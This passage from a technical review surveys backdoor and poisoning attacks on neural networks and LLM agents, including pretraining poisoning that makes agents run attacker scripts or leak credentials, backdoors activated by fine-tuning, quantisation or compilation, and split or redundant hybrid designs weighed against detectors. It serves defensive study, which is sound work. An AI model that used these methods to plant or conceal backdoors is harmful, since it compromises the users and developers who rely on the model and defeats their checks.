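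The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the rule. The attack's lower efficiency when each batch held many poisoned examples supports this, because the model then took fewer such steps per example.

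Souly and colleagues tested an easy payload, gibberish, on models that had not gone through the training that turns a raw language model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server.

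With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that occurs in ordinary requests, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare string. The agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The exact figures are unreliable, because that result comes from one training run and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%. Still, the backdoor seldom fired even with ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Their number applies to a simple behaviour measured early, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a general threshold.

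### Why clean training weakens a learned backdoor

Fine-tuning data normally contain no triggered examples, so the second term of the poisoning objective disappears and nothing maintains the attacker's rule. The rule also shares weights with the model's ordinary abilities, and updates that improve those abilities can damage it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean update as

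$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}$$

The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ is the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the backdoor is strong. The weights are $\theta$ before the update and $\theta'$ after it, and $\eta$ is the step size. $G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and the clean update raises the backdoor loss. If they point in similar directions, clean training reinforces the backdoor.

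According to the formula, a backdoor might last because it starts out strong or because its gradient is compatible with that of the clean task. Zhan and colleagues varied each property while holding the other roughly constant. After identical fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% attack success rate and the strongest up to 95%. Greater compatibility also helped backdoors last, though less regularly. The formula's approximation is accurate only for a small step, but a real fine-tuning run takes thousands of steps, during which both gradients change.

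Souly and colleagues also found that the starting point affects how quickly a backdoor fades. They poisoned models in several patterns until the attack almost always worked, then continued pretraining on clean data. The backdoors faded at different rates, so two models that look equally compromised at release may differ after further training.

### Agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

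Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through the two training stages commonly used to turn a language model into a software-engineering agent. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate recorded solutions. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own attempts at tasks and adjusts its weights accordingly. The researchers first trained three Qwen coding models to send a file of credentials to the attacker whenever a particular comment appeared in the code they were reading. They then applied 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning and 150 steps of clean reinforcement learning.

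Before the clean training, the attack succeeded on every test input. The researchers also tested PersistBD, a version that the attacker trains further before release to increase its strength and compatibility. The attacker uses separate data for this training and doesn't see the developer's data.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | PersistBD after fine-tuning | PersistBD after reinforcement learning |
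|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in attack success, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. Zhan and colleagues report that *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found the same with agents for other tasks, where reinforcement learning made the agents better at their work but left attack success essentially unchanged. The reason is not yet known. In a second test, with the trigger placed earlier in the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 inputs, so the rise amounts to six more successes and may be due to chance.

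The largest model solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before the researchers inserted the backdoor and only 20 afterward. A developer who compared the supplied model with the public original would notice the drop. Zhan and colleagues state that PersistBD preserves ordinary performance, but their baseline is a model that already contains a backdoor.

Poison from pretraining can also last through these stages. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent, attack success with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poison in that case was a set of documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting a system. Attack success was only 3.2% when the documents instead showed example conversations in which an assistant followed the rule. Hu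 and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but does not correct something the model has learned as a fact.

The evidence conflicts on whether poisoning lasts better in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, final attack success with the file-path trigger was 13.1% in the smallest model and rose to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for an attack that uses comments in public discussions to favour one company or product over another. After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift in preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. That attack has no trigger, so clean training may contradict it directly, which it can't do with a backdoor. All these models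 are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Other attackers choose the trigger with later training in mind. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes P-Trojan, a method in which the attacker selects trigger words whose gradients align with those of clean tasks. The paper reports more than 99% persistence after the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models on several different tasks in succession. This figure is not directly comparable with the 76% for PersistBD, because Zhan and colleagues added reinforcement learning and required the model to issue a specific malicious command in the middle of a long task.

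A backdoor can partly survive fine-tuning on an unrelated task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a language model that reveals its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After fine-tuning to classify news articles, the model still did so about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor before fine-tuning, so a user testing accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

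### Distillation with clean data

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student starts with its own weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the teacher's outputs. If the student's training images never contain the trigger, those outputs never show the backdoor behavior, and the student doesn't learn it.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on ImageNet. Four conventional backdoors, including BadNets, succeeded on 96% to nearly 100% of triggered images in the teacher but on less than 1% in the student. Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes would give 0.1%.

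The researchers then designed a backdoor that does transfer. For the trigger, they searched clean images for a pattern that a few per cent of them already share, such as a similar patch in one corner or a similar overall distribution of light and dark. They changed only the labels of those images. The teacher learns to give the attacker's label whenever the pattern appears, and because the pattern is common, the student learns the same response during ordinary distillation. To use the backdoor, the attacker copies the pattern into another image. Attack success in the students ranged from 94.8% to 99.0%, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as "above 96%".

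Using a natural trigger lowered the ResNet-50 teacher's clean accuracy from 76.7% to 73.1% with the corner patch and to 74.6% with the light pattern, probably because ordinary images also set off the backdoor. The attack depends on the student's data too. Attack success fell to zero when the researchers distilled on a set of images that left out the attacker's target class.

### Backdoors that a later step activates

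Anyone who knew the trigger could detect most of the backdoors above by trying it on the released model. Hu and colleagues' agent is a partial exception. The attack had a low success rate after pretraining because the raw model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the test presented the trigger. The backdoor emerged only when clean fine-tuning taught the model that format.

Other attackers produce this delay deliberately. Jin and colleagues built a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) built one that is activated by quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The attack in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* relies on compilation.

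| Step | Model tested | Attack success before the step | Attack success after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | ResNet-50, aerial photographs | 0.01% | 87% |
| Quantisation | Six language models used as agents | 0% | 76–100% |
| Compilation | Six image classifiers | About the level of random guessing | 97–100% |

The testers in these experiments knew the trigger. A tester who did not know it would have been even less likely to find the backdoor before the step.

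#### Fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues' attack has three stages. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a public model on data similar to the victim's, and searches for a trigger that works on those copies but not on the original. The attacker then trains the model on the poisoning objective. Finally, the attacker trains it to score another label above the attacker's label on triggered images. This hides the backdoor behaviour without fully erasing the internal features behind it, and the victim's fine-tuning on clean data brings the behaviour back.

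Jin and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to the second stage, in which the model learns the backdoor together with the victim's kind of task, so that both depend on the same features. Consistent with this, checkpoints that had learned the ordinary task better had higher attack success after fine-tuning. But the correlation was moderate, and in another attack the model also learned the ordinary task without any benefit to the attack.

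The 0.01% in the table is weaker evidence of concealment than it appears, because the released model could not yet do the task. Before fine-tuning, it classified the aerial photographs with 2% accuracy, roughly chance for 45 classes. The attacker also has to guess the victim's task fairly closely. With a backdoor prepared for photographs of house numbers, the trigger changed the model's answer to the attacker's digit on 45% of eligible images when the victim fine-tuned on such photographs, but on 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits.

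*Watch your steps* (2025) introduced a similar attack on language models, called FAB. During training, the attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the harmful behaviour emerges after the user fine-tunes the model. A separate loss term keeps the released model's answers close to the original's. FAB needs no trigger in the input, so it is broader than a conventional backdoor. The model would behave normally in tests before fine-tuning, but ordinary prompts could reveal the harm afterwards. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), FAB's developers tested it only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and it worked much less well when the user's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour.

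#### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. If the values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can therefore move a weight anywhere within that range without affecting the quantised model.

Liu and Yan's attack builds on a method that Egashira and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker first trains a malicious model with weights $\theta_h$. The attacker then trains it again to behave well, but keeps each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. The final weights $\theta_*$ satisfy

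$$Q(\theta_*) = Q(\theta_h)$$

where $Q$ is the rounding operation. At full precision the model uses $\theta_*$ and behaves well. After quantisation it is identical to the quantised malicious model.

Liu and Yan tested three payloads on six models, including one that makes an agent call a tool of the attacker's choice. The trigger never worked at full precision. The 76–100% in the table is the range of the highest attack success among three common formats for each model and payload, and 12 of the 18 results exceeded 90%. They also ran one set of stored weights on two servers that differed only in the quantisation setting. The full-precision server behaved normally, and the 4-bit server gave the attacker's response every time they presented the trigger.

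The attack's success depends on how the user's software rounds weights. It still succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ, which rounds each weight separately, but never with GPTQ, which adjusts each weight according to the rounding errors in others. GPTQ is still not safe in general, since *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites attacks designed for it. That paper's own attack needs only a malicious adapter, a small file of extra weights that users add to a model they already trust. *Mind the Gap* (2025) targets GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers.

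In many of these attacks, quantisation is the only trigger. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) traces the idea from image classifiers to language models that become harmful without any special input. *ReQOR* (2026) lists three such behaviours: inserting the attacker's content into answers, refusing harmless requests, and complying with harmful ones. A tester could notice any of these in the quantised model without knowing a trigger input. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a test at the original precision leaves out the quantisation step that activates the behaviour.

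#### Compilation

Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. Compilers merge and reorder operations to make a model faster, which slightly changes its intermediate values. When *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* tested ordinary models, compilation changed their outputs by less than a millionth, too little to alter any of the predictions checked.

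The attack magnifies this difference. The attacker chooses a trigger that produces unusually high values early in the network, and sets a threshold between the slightly different values that the original and compiled models compute for a triggered image. Only the compiled model's value crosses the threshold, and the attacker trains the later layers to give the chosen label when that happens. Clean images rarely cross it in either version, so the two models agreed on more than 99.9% of them, and comparing their answers on ordinary test images would not expose the attack.

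This attack uses an unmodified compiler. The attacker changes only the weights, so the backdoor counts as learned even though it appears when the graph is compiled. It can also depend on a specific compiler and processor. One version succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images with a particular compiler on a graphics processor, but stayed at chance level with the same compiler on an ordinary processor and with two other compilers. A test on the wrong hardware would therefore miss the backdoor.

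The researchers also examined 100 popular public models and, in 31 of them, found inputs for which compilation changed the prediction. They searched for inputs that left the model almost undecided between two answers, where any small numerical change can switch the prediction. The results show that compilation can change predictions without an attacker, and are not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor in these models.

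### Hybrids that pass a test at release

None of these delayed attacks has an architectural part, but a supplier who controls the whole package could add one, because the attacks leave the graph unchanged. Suppose the supplier ships a redundant hybrid whose learned part works only after quantisation. A defender finds the extra branch in the graph, removes it and tries the trigger on the full-precision model, which now answers correctly. When the defender quantises the model for deployment, the same trigger works again through the weights.

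If fine-tuning activates the learned part of a hybrid backdoor, a defender who fine-tunes on clean data to weaken the backdoor could strengthen it instead. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, clean fine-tuning raised attack success from almost nothing to 87%. A split hybrid could be even harder to find at release if its graph responds only to an internal signal that the weights produce after quantisation or compilation. The trigger would then have no effect on the released model, even with both parts in place.

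## How the two parts combine and when one survives the other's removal

Childress and colleagues write in their survey that one component of a hybrid backdoor can survive "even if the other is mitigated". The surviving component still works as a backdoor in some hybrids but not in others, depending on how the attacker joined the two parts.

### Redundant, split and supporting hybrids

In a redundant hybrid, either part alone produces the attacker's behaviour. A traffic-sign classifier might have a branch in its graph that forces the label "speed limit" whenever a yellow square appears, and weights that learned the same rule from poisoned data. The backdoor survives if a defender only cuts out the branch or only retrains the weights.

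In a split hybrid, each part is harmless alone. The weights might make one internal value unusually high when the yellow square appears. A branch in the graph then changes the label whenever that value is high. If the defender retrains the model, the value no longer responds to the square, so it doesn't trigger the branch. If the defender removes the branch instead, the square still raises the value, but the label doesn't change.

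In a supporting hybrid, one part makes the other stronger or easier to restore. For example, an architecture might make a network learn a trigger unusually quickly. Cleaning the weights removes the backdoor, but it returns if the developer retrains the model on the same poisoned data.

A defender who knew the trigger could tell these apart by measuring attack success with both parts in place and again with each part removed separately.

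| Relation | Attack success with both parts | Attack success after removing one | Does the backdoor survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | High | High | Yes |
| Split | High | Near zero | No |
| Supporting | High | Lower, or near zero until something restores it | Depends on which part remains and what happens to the model next |

The survey makes the same statement about survival for all three hybrids, although their rows in its table differ. Row D1 describes "redundant triggers", and row D2 describes poisoning that "supports" the other part. Row D3 resembles a split hybrid because each piece is harmless by itself, yet the survey describes the resulting triggers as "robust". A backdoor that needs all of its pieces may be hard to notice, but removing any one of them disables it.

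The leftover half of a split hybrid still deserves attention because a later update can restore the missing half. For example, a defender might retrain the weights but leave the branch in the graph. If the defender later installs the supplier's updated weights and they contain the missing signal, the backdoor is complete again.

### An illustration with numbers

Some invented figures show how much the relation matters. Suppose that graph cleaning succeeds 90% of the time and weight cleaning 80% of the time, and that the two succeed or fail independently. A redundant hybrid stops working only if both succeed, so the chance that it survives is

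$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.8) = 0.28$$

A split hybrid keeps working only if both fail:

$$0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$$

The same defender therefore leaves a working backdoor in 28% of redundant cases and 2% of split ones. A defender who cleans only the graph leaves one in all redundant cases, because the learned part is untouched, and in 10% of split ones.

Inspection favours the attacker in the opposite way. Suppose that inspections catch the two parts of a redundant hybrid 50% and 60% of the time. At least one alarm sounds in

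$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.80$$

or 80% of cases. If the parts of a split hybrid are harder to notice, and inspections catch each of them only 10% of the time, at least one alarm sounds in

$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.9) = 0.19$$

or 19% of cases.

In practice, the outcomes of removing the two parts would probably not be independent. A defender who finds one part is likely to search harder for the other, and a rushed defender may miss both. With the same individual rates but any degree of dependence, a redundant hybrid would survive cleaning between 20% and 30% of the time, and a split hybrid between 0% and 10%. The redundant hybrid always survives at least as often as the split one.

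### Persistence against exposure

A redundant hybrid is harder to remove but easier to detect, because each part is a complete backdoor that a defender might find. Splitting one backdoor across the two parts makes it harder to detect, but repairing either part is enough to stop it. The better design for an attacker depends on what the defender does with a suspect model. With the same invented rates, the chances of a working backdoor reaching deployment are as follows.

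| Defender's policy | Redundant hybrid | Split hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect every model and reject any that raises an alarm | 20% | 81% |
| Clean every model without inspecting it | 28% | 2% |
| Inspect every model, then clean those that pass | 6% | 2% |

Inspection alone is weakest against the split hybrid, and cleaning alone is weakest against the redundant one. Since the defender doesn't know which kind the attacker built, if any, there is a case for cleaning both parts of high-risk models even when inspection has found nothing.

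The 10% detection rate is the most doubtful of these assumptions. A low rate is reasonable for behavioural tests that run one part without the other, because they can't detect a part that never changes an answer by itself. But an extra branch is visible in the graph even if it does nothing, so someone comparing the file with a trusted record of the intended architecture should be about as likely to notice a split hybrid's branch as a redundant hybrid's.

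### HAMLOCK, a backdoor split between weights and a chip

The best-measured split attack is *HAMLOCK*, which researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida released in October 2025. It does not meet the definition of a hybrid backdoor because its second part is a hardware circuit rather than a branch in the architecture. But its results are the closest available measurement of what happens when an attacker splits a backdoor between the weights and something that retraining cannot reach.

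The attack targets custom chips for small devices, whose makers often outsource design or manufacture. In one scenario, the victim downloads an altered model from a public repository and sends it to a malicious chip manufacturer. In another, the victim trains a clean model and the manufacturer alters it after receiving it. In the second scenario, the victim has little reason to inspect the model because they trained it themselves.

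The attacker changes between one and three neurons so that they respond strongly to the trigger. For a neuron with activation $a(x)$, the aim is to find a threshold $\tau$ such that

$$a(x) < \tau < a(x')$$

where $x$ is an ordinary image and $x'$ is the same image with the trigger. The later layers hardly react to this change, so the model still gives the correct label. A small circuit on the chip monitors the altered neurons. When all of them exceed their thresholds, the circuit adds a large number to the output score for the attacker's class, which then beats every other class.

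The single-neuron version uses a first-layer neuron, which reads the pixels directly and can respond to the trigger's position alone. The three-neuron version spreads the neurons over randomly chosen layers to make them harder to find. Deeper neurons distinguish triggered images from clean ones less reliably, but a clean image is unlikely to push all three over their thresholds at once.

#### Attack success and cost

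The researchers tested image classifiers on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Without the circuit, the altered models gave the attacker's label on at most 0.6% of triggered images. With the circuit, attack success was 100% for the single-neuron versions and between 93% and 100% for the three-neuron version. The largest drop in clean accuracy was 2.8 percentage points, on ImageNet, and most other drops were much smaller.

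Adding neurons made the attack more reliable but also more visible. In one series of tests on CIFAR-10, attack success rose from 74% with one neuron in a randomly chosen layer to 97.7% with nine neurons in nine layers, while clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.3%. The attacker needs little data, since five clean images gave the three-neuron version about 70% success and 500 gave it about 98%.

The circuit added at most 0.1% to the area of the chip. It added no more than 0.05% to power consumption in two of the three chip designs, but 1.14% or 3.39% in the third, much smaller design. These are estimates from chip-design software. The researchers call the circuit undetectable, but they did not run any of the usual tests for malicious hardware. They argue that such tests are impractical here because a tester would have to find the trigger by chance and the extra power is too small to stand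 out from normal variation between chips. This argument is untested, though it may well be right for the larger chips.

The circuit can also combine triggers. In a preliminary experiment, one version required two patterns in different corners of the image. The attack succeeded 0% of the time with either pattern alone and 100% of the time with both, so a tester who correctly reconstructed only one pattern would not have found the backdoor by trying it.

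#### Results against each defence

Most of the defences ran on the model without the circuit. The detectors in the second and third rows are meant to separate triggered images from clean ones. Their score, AUC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse and MNTD | Look for signs of a backdoor in a model | Flagged none of the altered models |
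| IBD-PSC and TED | Look for triggered images, using the model's internal values | AUC of 0.47–0.51 |
| STRIP and BBCaL | Look for triggered images, using only the model's outputs | AUC of 0.37–0.60 with the circuit active |
| Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, BEAGLE and CLP | Retrain or prune the model | Attack success still 100% with one neuron and 89.5–100% with three |
| Neural Attention Distillation and Democratic Training | Retrain the model by other methods | Attack success still 100% with one neuron and 90.1–95.7% with three |

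The results for IBD-PSC and TED are the clearest evidence that splitting a backdoor hides it. Both easily caught triggered images in DFBA, a comparison attack that places the whole backdoor in the weights, with AUC scores between 0.89 and 1. Against the split attack, they had no wrong answers to detect and did no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that changes the model's label, and in the split attack no pattern does so until the circuit is present. But its failure there is weaker evidence about splitting, as is MNTD's, because both methods also failed to flag any of the DFBA models.

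The results for STRIP and BBCaL are also less informative. The researchers also ran both detectors with the circuit active, which was a fair test of whether they could catch the complete backdoor, but they mostly missed DFBA as well. They may have failed because they are weak detectors or because of the type of trigger, rather than because of the split.

BEAGLE, which fine-tunes a model on examples that contain the trigger, didn't remove the signal even when the researchers gave it examples made with the exact attack. The model already labelled those images correctly, so they gave training no error to correct and served only as ordinary extra data. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on them may even reinforce the altered neurons.

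The paper's data don't fully support two of its claims. It reports 100% attack success after retraining in all settings, but only the single-neuron versions achieved this. It also presents the attack as evading defences without adaptation, although the researchers adjusted the single-neuron version before testing it against pruning.

The researchers did not test retraining from scratch. New random weights would almost certainly destroy the neurons' special response, leaving the circuit nothing to detect. Retraining would help a victim who downloaded an altered model, but not a victim whose manufacturer alters the weights after receiving them.

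These results suggest that the illustration's 80% success rate for weight cleaning is too high for a split hybrid cleaned only by fine-tuning or pruning. If weight cleaning always failed and graph cleaning still succeeded 90% of the time, a split hybrid would survive in 10% of cases rather than 2%.

#### Ordinary poisoning did not fit the detector

Before designing their own weight changes, the researchers tried a simpler combination. They trained a model on BadNets-style poisoned data and looked for a neuron that a circuit could use to recognise the trigger. They found none, because each neuron's values on triggered images overlapped with its values on clean images. This overlap occurs because an ordinary learned backdoor spreads its response over many neurons. A circuit could have monitored a large group of neurons, but it would have been bigger and easier to detect.

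So an attacker can't necessarily make a split backdoor by adding a detector to whatever poisoning produces. One part has to supply the signal that the other detects. This supports the view that two attackers working separately, or one attacker who can't see the final weights, would struggle to build a split backdoor. The finding applies less directly to software, where a branch in the graph could read many neurons without a chip's limits on size and power.

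#### What changes if the second part is in the graph

A graph-based version would lose much of the protection that hardware provides. If both parts arrive in one file, anyone who runs the file runs the complete backdoor, and triggered images get the attacker's label, as with a conventional backdoor. IBD-PSC and TED missed *HAMLOCK* because the researchers ran them on the model without the circuit. A split hybrid would have the same advantage only if its branch were added after testing, for instance by a tampered exporter or compiler. Comparing the graphs before and after export could then reveal the branch, but a circuit in a chip cannot be found by inspecting the model file.

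Briglia and colleagues' graph-based backdoor combines a gate in the architecture with numbers saved among the weights, and neither part has any effect without the other. The attacker writes the numbers directly into the file, so the attack does not show whether poisoned training could produce them instead.

### Why training may not produce a redundant copy

A redundant hybrid, in which either part is enough for the attack, seems easier to build because the parts don't have to work together. But if a developer trains a backdoored architecture on poisoned data, the architectural backdoor can prevent the model from learning the one in the data.

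Suppose the branch in the graph already forces the attacker's label on triggered images. For the usual classification loss, the gradient at the output scores $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - y^*$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to each class and $y^*$ is a list with 1 for the attacker's label and 0 for the rest. If the branch makes the model almost certain of the attacker's label, $p$ is nearly equal to $y^*$ and the gradient is close to zero. The poisoned examples look like examples the model has already mastered, so training has little reason to teach the weights the same rule. When the defender later removes the branch, there may be no learned backdoor behind it.

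Langford and colleagues' design has the same effect for a different reason. It blocks the gradient from triggered examples to the weights before it.

This is a prediction from the mathematics, and it would not hold for a branch that fires weakly or responds to a different trigger. If it is correct, a redundant hybrid is more likely to come from someone who planted the parts at different times, such as a supplier who trained a poisoned model and added a branch at export, than from training a backdoored architecture on poisoned data in a single run. The same mechanism could hinder a defender, because a branch still in place may protect the learned part from corrective training, so the order in which the parts are removed may matter.

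### Poisoned data in a searched architecture

*The Dark Side of AutoML* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains the most direct experiment on an architectural part and poisoned training. It describes EVAS, an attack that uses automated architecture search to find a network design with a built-in weakness. The attacker publishes only the design, then exploits the weakness after the victim trains the network on clean data.

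EVAS succeeded where the modified DARTS search by Bober-Irizar and colleagues had not, partly because it asks less of the architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues wanted a network that reacted to one fixed pattern. Pang and colleagues let a second neural network, the trigger generator, make a different pattern for every image. They look for an architecture $\alpha$ and a generator $g$ that together make this quantity small:

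$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\alpha(x;\theta_\alpha),\,y) + \lambda\,\ell(f_\alpha(g(x);\theta_\alpha),\,t)\big]$$

Here $\theta_\alpha$ stands for the weights that architecture $\alpha$ learns through clean training. The first term is small when the network labels ordinary images correctly, and the second is small when it gives the attacker's label $t$ to images the generator has altered. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two. The formula resembles the poisoning objective, but the attacker changes the architecture and the generator instead of the victim's weights.

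Training every candidate design and a generator for each would take too long, so the researchers estimate how easily a generator would learn to fool an untrained network with a given design, averaged over random starting weights. Among 900 random designs, those estimated to be easier to fool were markedly more vulnerable after training. The search starts with a pool of random designs, makes small changes to the best ones and discards the oldest. It covers 15,625 possible designs, all made from ordinary operations such as convolution and pooling.

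The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10. For each design, the researchers trained a model on clean data and trained a generator to attack it. They then kept the generator fixed while fine-tuning the model or retraining it from scratch.

| Design | After initial training | After clean fine-tuning | After clean retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by EVAS | 81.5% | 74.4% | 64.6% |
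| ResNet-18 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 31.2% |
| First random design | 53.2% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| Second random design | 47.0% | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The searched design is consistently more vulnerable, and much of the difference survives retraining. But the generator also fooled a clean ResNet-18 on 59.7% of images, so much of the paper's reported attack success comes from the general weakness of image classifiers to carefully chosen changes. The searched architecture adds about 22 percentage points to the success rate, or 33 after retraining. It is a much weaker architectural component than a hard-wired detector, which keeps its full effect.

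This kind of backdoor is also harder to locate, because the design has no suspicious branch for a reviewer to remove. The researchers can only suggest that certain combinations of convolutions form "shortcuts" for recognising triggers. An appendix to the 2022 preprint of the same work, *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, lists 32 close variants of one design, with attack success ranging from 48% to 87%. Changing a single convolution in the most vulnerable variant reduced attack success from 87% to 54% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. A defender might therefore weaken this kind of backdoor by making a small change to the design and retraining, although the paper doesn't test that as a defence.

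#### The test with poisoned fine-tuning

Pang and colleagues also added a few triggered images to the fine-tuning data. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, attack success rose to about 100%, and clean accuracy was unaffected. In a dataset of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, that would be five images. The researchers conclude that other attacks, such as data poisoning, can greatly strengthen an architectural backdoor.

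This is a supporting hybrid, with one part in the architecture and another in the training data. The combination works better than the architecture alone, but it's unclear whether the architecture made the poisoning more effective, because the researchers report no poisoned fine-tuning of ResNet-18 or a random design. A few images from a trained trigger generator might have had the same effect on any network. In that case, the attack's success would come almost entirely from the learned part rather than the searched architecture.

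The researchers also did not test whether one part survives the other's removal. They could have cleaned the weights to see whether attack success returned to 74%, or trained an ordinary architecture on the poisoned data. The earlier figures suggest that after cleaning, the architecture would still leave the model more vulnerable than ResNet-18, but attack success would no longer be close to 100%. Removing only one part would probably weaken the backdoor without eliminating it.

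### When a cleaned model learns the backdoor again

Events after the repair can affect whether a supporting hybrid survives. If the developer uses poisoned data still in storage for the next round of training, the backdoor can return to clean weights.

Childress and colleagues cite work by Min, Qin and colleagues as showing that models which seemed clean after pruning or other treatment rapidly regained high attack success when they encountered a small amount of poisoned data. In that case the supporting part is a trace left in the weights rather than anything in the graph. A low attack success rate immediately after cleaning therefore doesn't show how the model will respond to its next training run.

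The EVAS architectures, which were found by search, remain more susceptible to attack after clean retraining. However, attack success with the original generator fell from 81.5% to 64.6%, and the experiment that brought attack success to about 100% required new poisoned data. The survey describes this work but claims that in searched architectures a hard-wired branch remains after retraining and ordinary training "will quickly re-learn suitable weights", so the attacker needs little or no further effort. The results don't support this stronger claim, and the EVAS designs contain no hard-wired branch.

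Architectures may also differ in how readily they learn a backdoor from poisoned data. *Mithridates* (2023) proposes a defence that measures how well a model resists learning a simple artificial backdoor, then searches for training settings that increase this resistance. The paper notes that automatic architecture selection is a similar search, so developers could make backdoor resistance one of its goals, though it illustrates this only with a toy example. If resistance varies substantially between designs, an attacker could tamper with the search to favour designs with little resistance, and the resulting network would relearn a backdoor faster than expected.

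The supporting part can also be outside the model. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes attacks on the components used to train reinforcement learning systems, which learn from the results of their own actions. One such component is the rollout buffer, which stores the system's recent experience. A tampered buffer is not used after training, but it distorts training so that the new weights contain a backdoor. The paper argues that a user could change the architecture, discard all the weights and retrain from scratch, and still get a backdoored model if one tampered component remained in the training pipeline.

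That attack leaves the architecture clean, so it isn't strictly a hybrid. But a defender could repair both the graph and the weights correctly and still fail, because the source of the learned part is in neither.

### The evidence behind the survey's hybrid rows

None of the sources the survey cites for its three hybrid rows tests whether one part of a backdoor survives the other's removal, though one comes closer than the survey's description suggests.

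The survey cites ImpNet for row D1, the redundant combination of a malicious design and a malicious compiler. It describes ImpNet as an attack that inserts a hidden branch during compilation. That branch is the only backdoor, so if someone removes it, there is no second one in the original design that would still work.

Row D2, which is about poisoning that supports a structural backdoor, cites Pang and colleagues. Their main attack uses clean training data, but their poisoned fine-tuning experiment fits the row. The survey doesn't mention that experiment. It also lists the preprint and the conference version as separate works, so a reader who counts citations might think two studies support the claim. The row's reference to hardware has no such support, and the failed attempt in *HAMLOCK* to combine ordinary poisoning with a circuit suggests that combining them is not straightforward.

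Row D3, which combines malicious design, poisoning and compilation, cites Bober-Irizar and colleagues, but they used BadNets poisoning only as a comparison attack, never in the same model as the architectural backdoor. The attacker in that work acts only through the definition of the network, so Pang and colleagues are wrong to state that its architectural detectors need poisoned training data to activate them.

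The argument that redundant hybrids survive the removal of one part therefore rests on separate experiments with each kind of backdoor, and on the fact that each repair leaves the other part alone. It is a strong argument if the attacker planted two complete backdoors. For split hybrids, *HAMLOCK* tested the backdoor without its second part, and it stopped working. For supporting hybrids, the poisoned EVAS experiment tested the two parts together but did not test removing either one. To fill the gap, researchers would need to build one model with both parts, measure attack success, then remove each part in turn and measure again. They would also need to compare the results with those of an ordinary architecture trained on the same poisoned data. Retraining each cleaned model on the original data would then show how easily the backdoor comes back.

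## Inspecting the architecture before and after export

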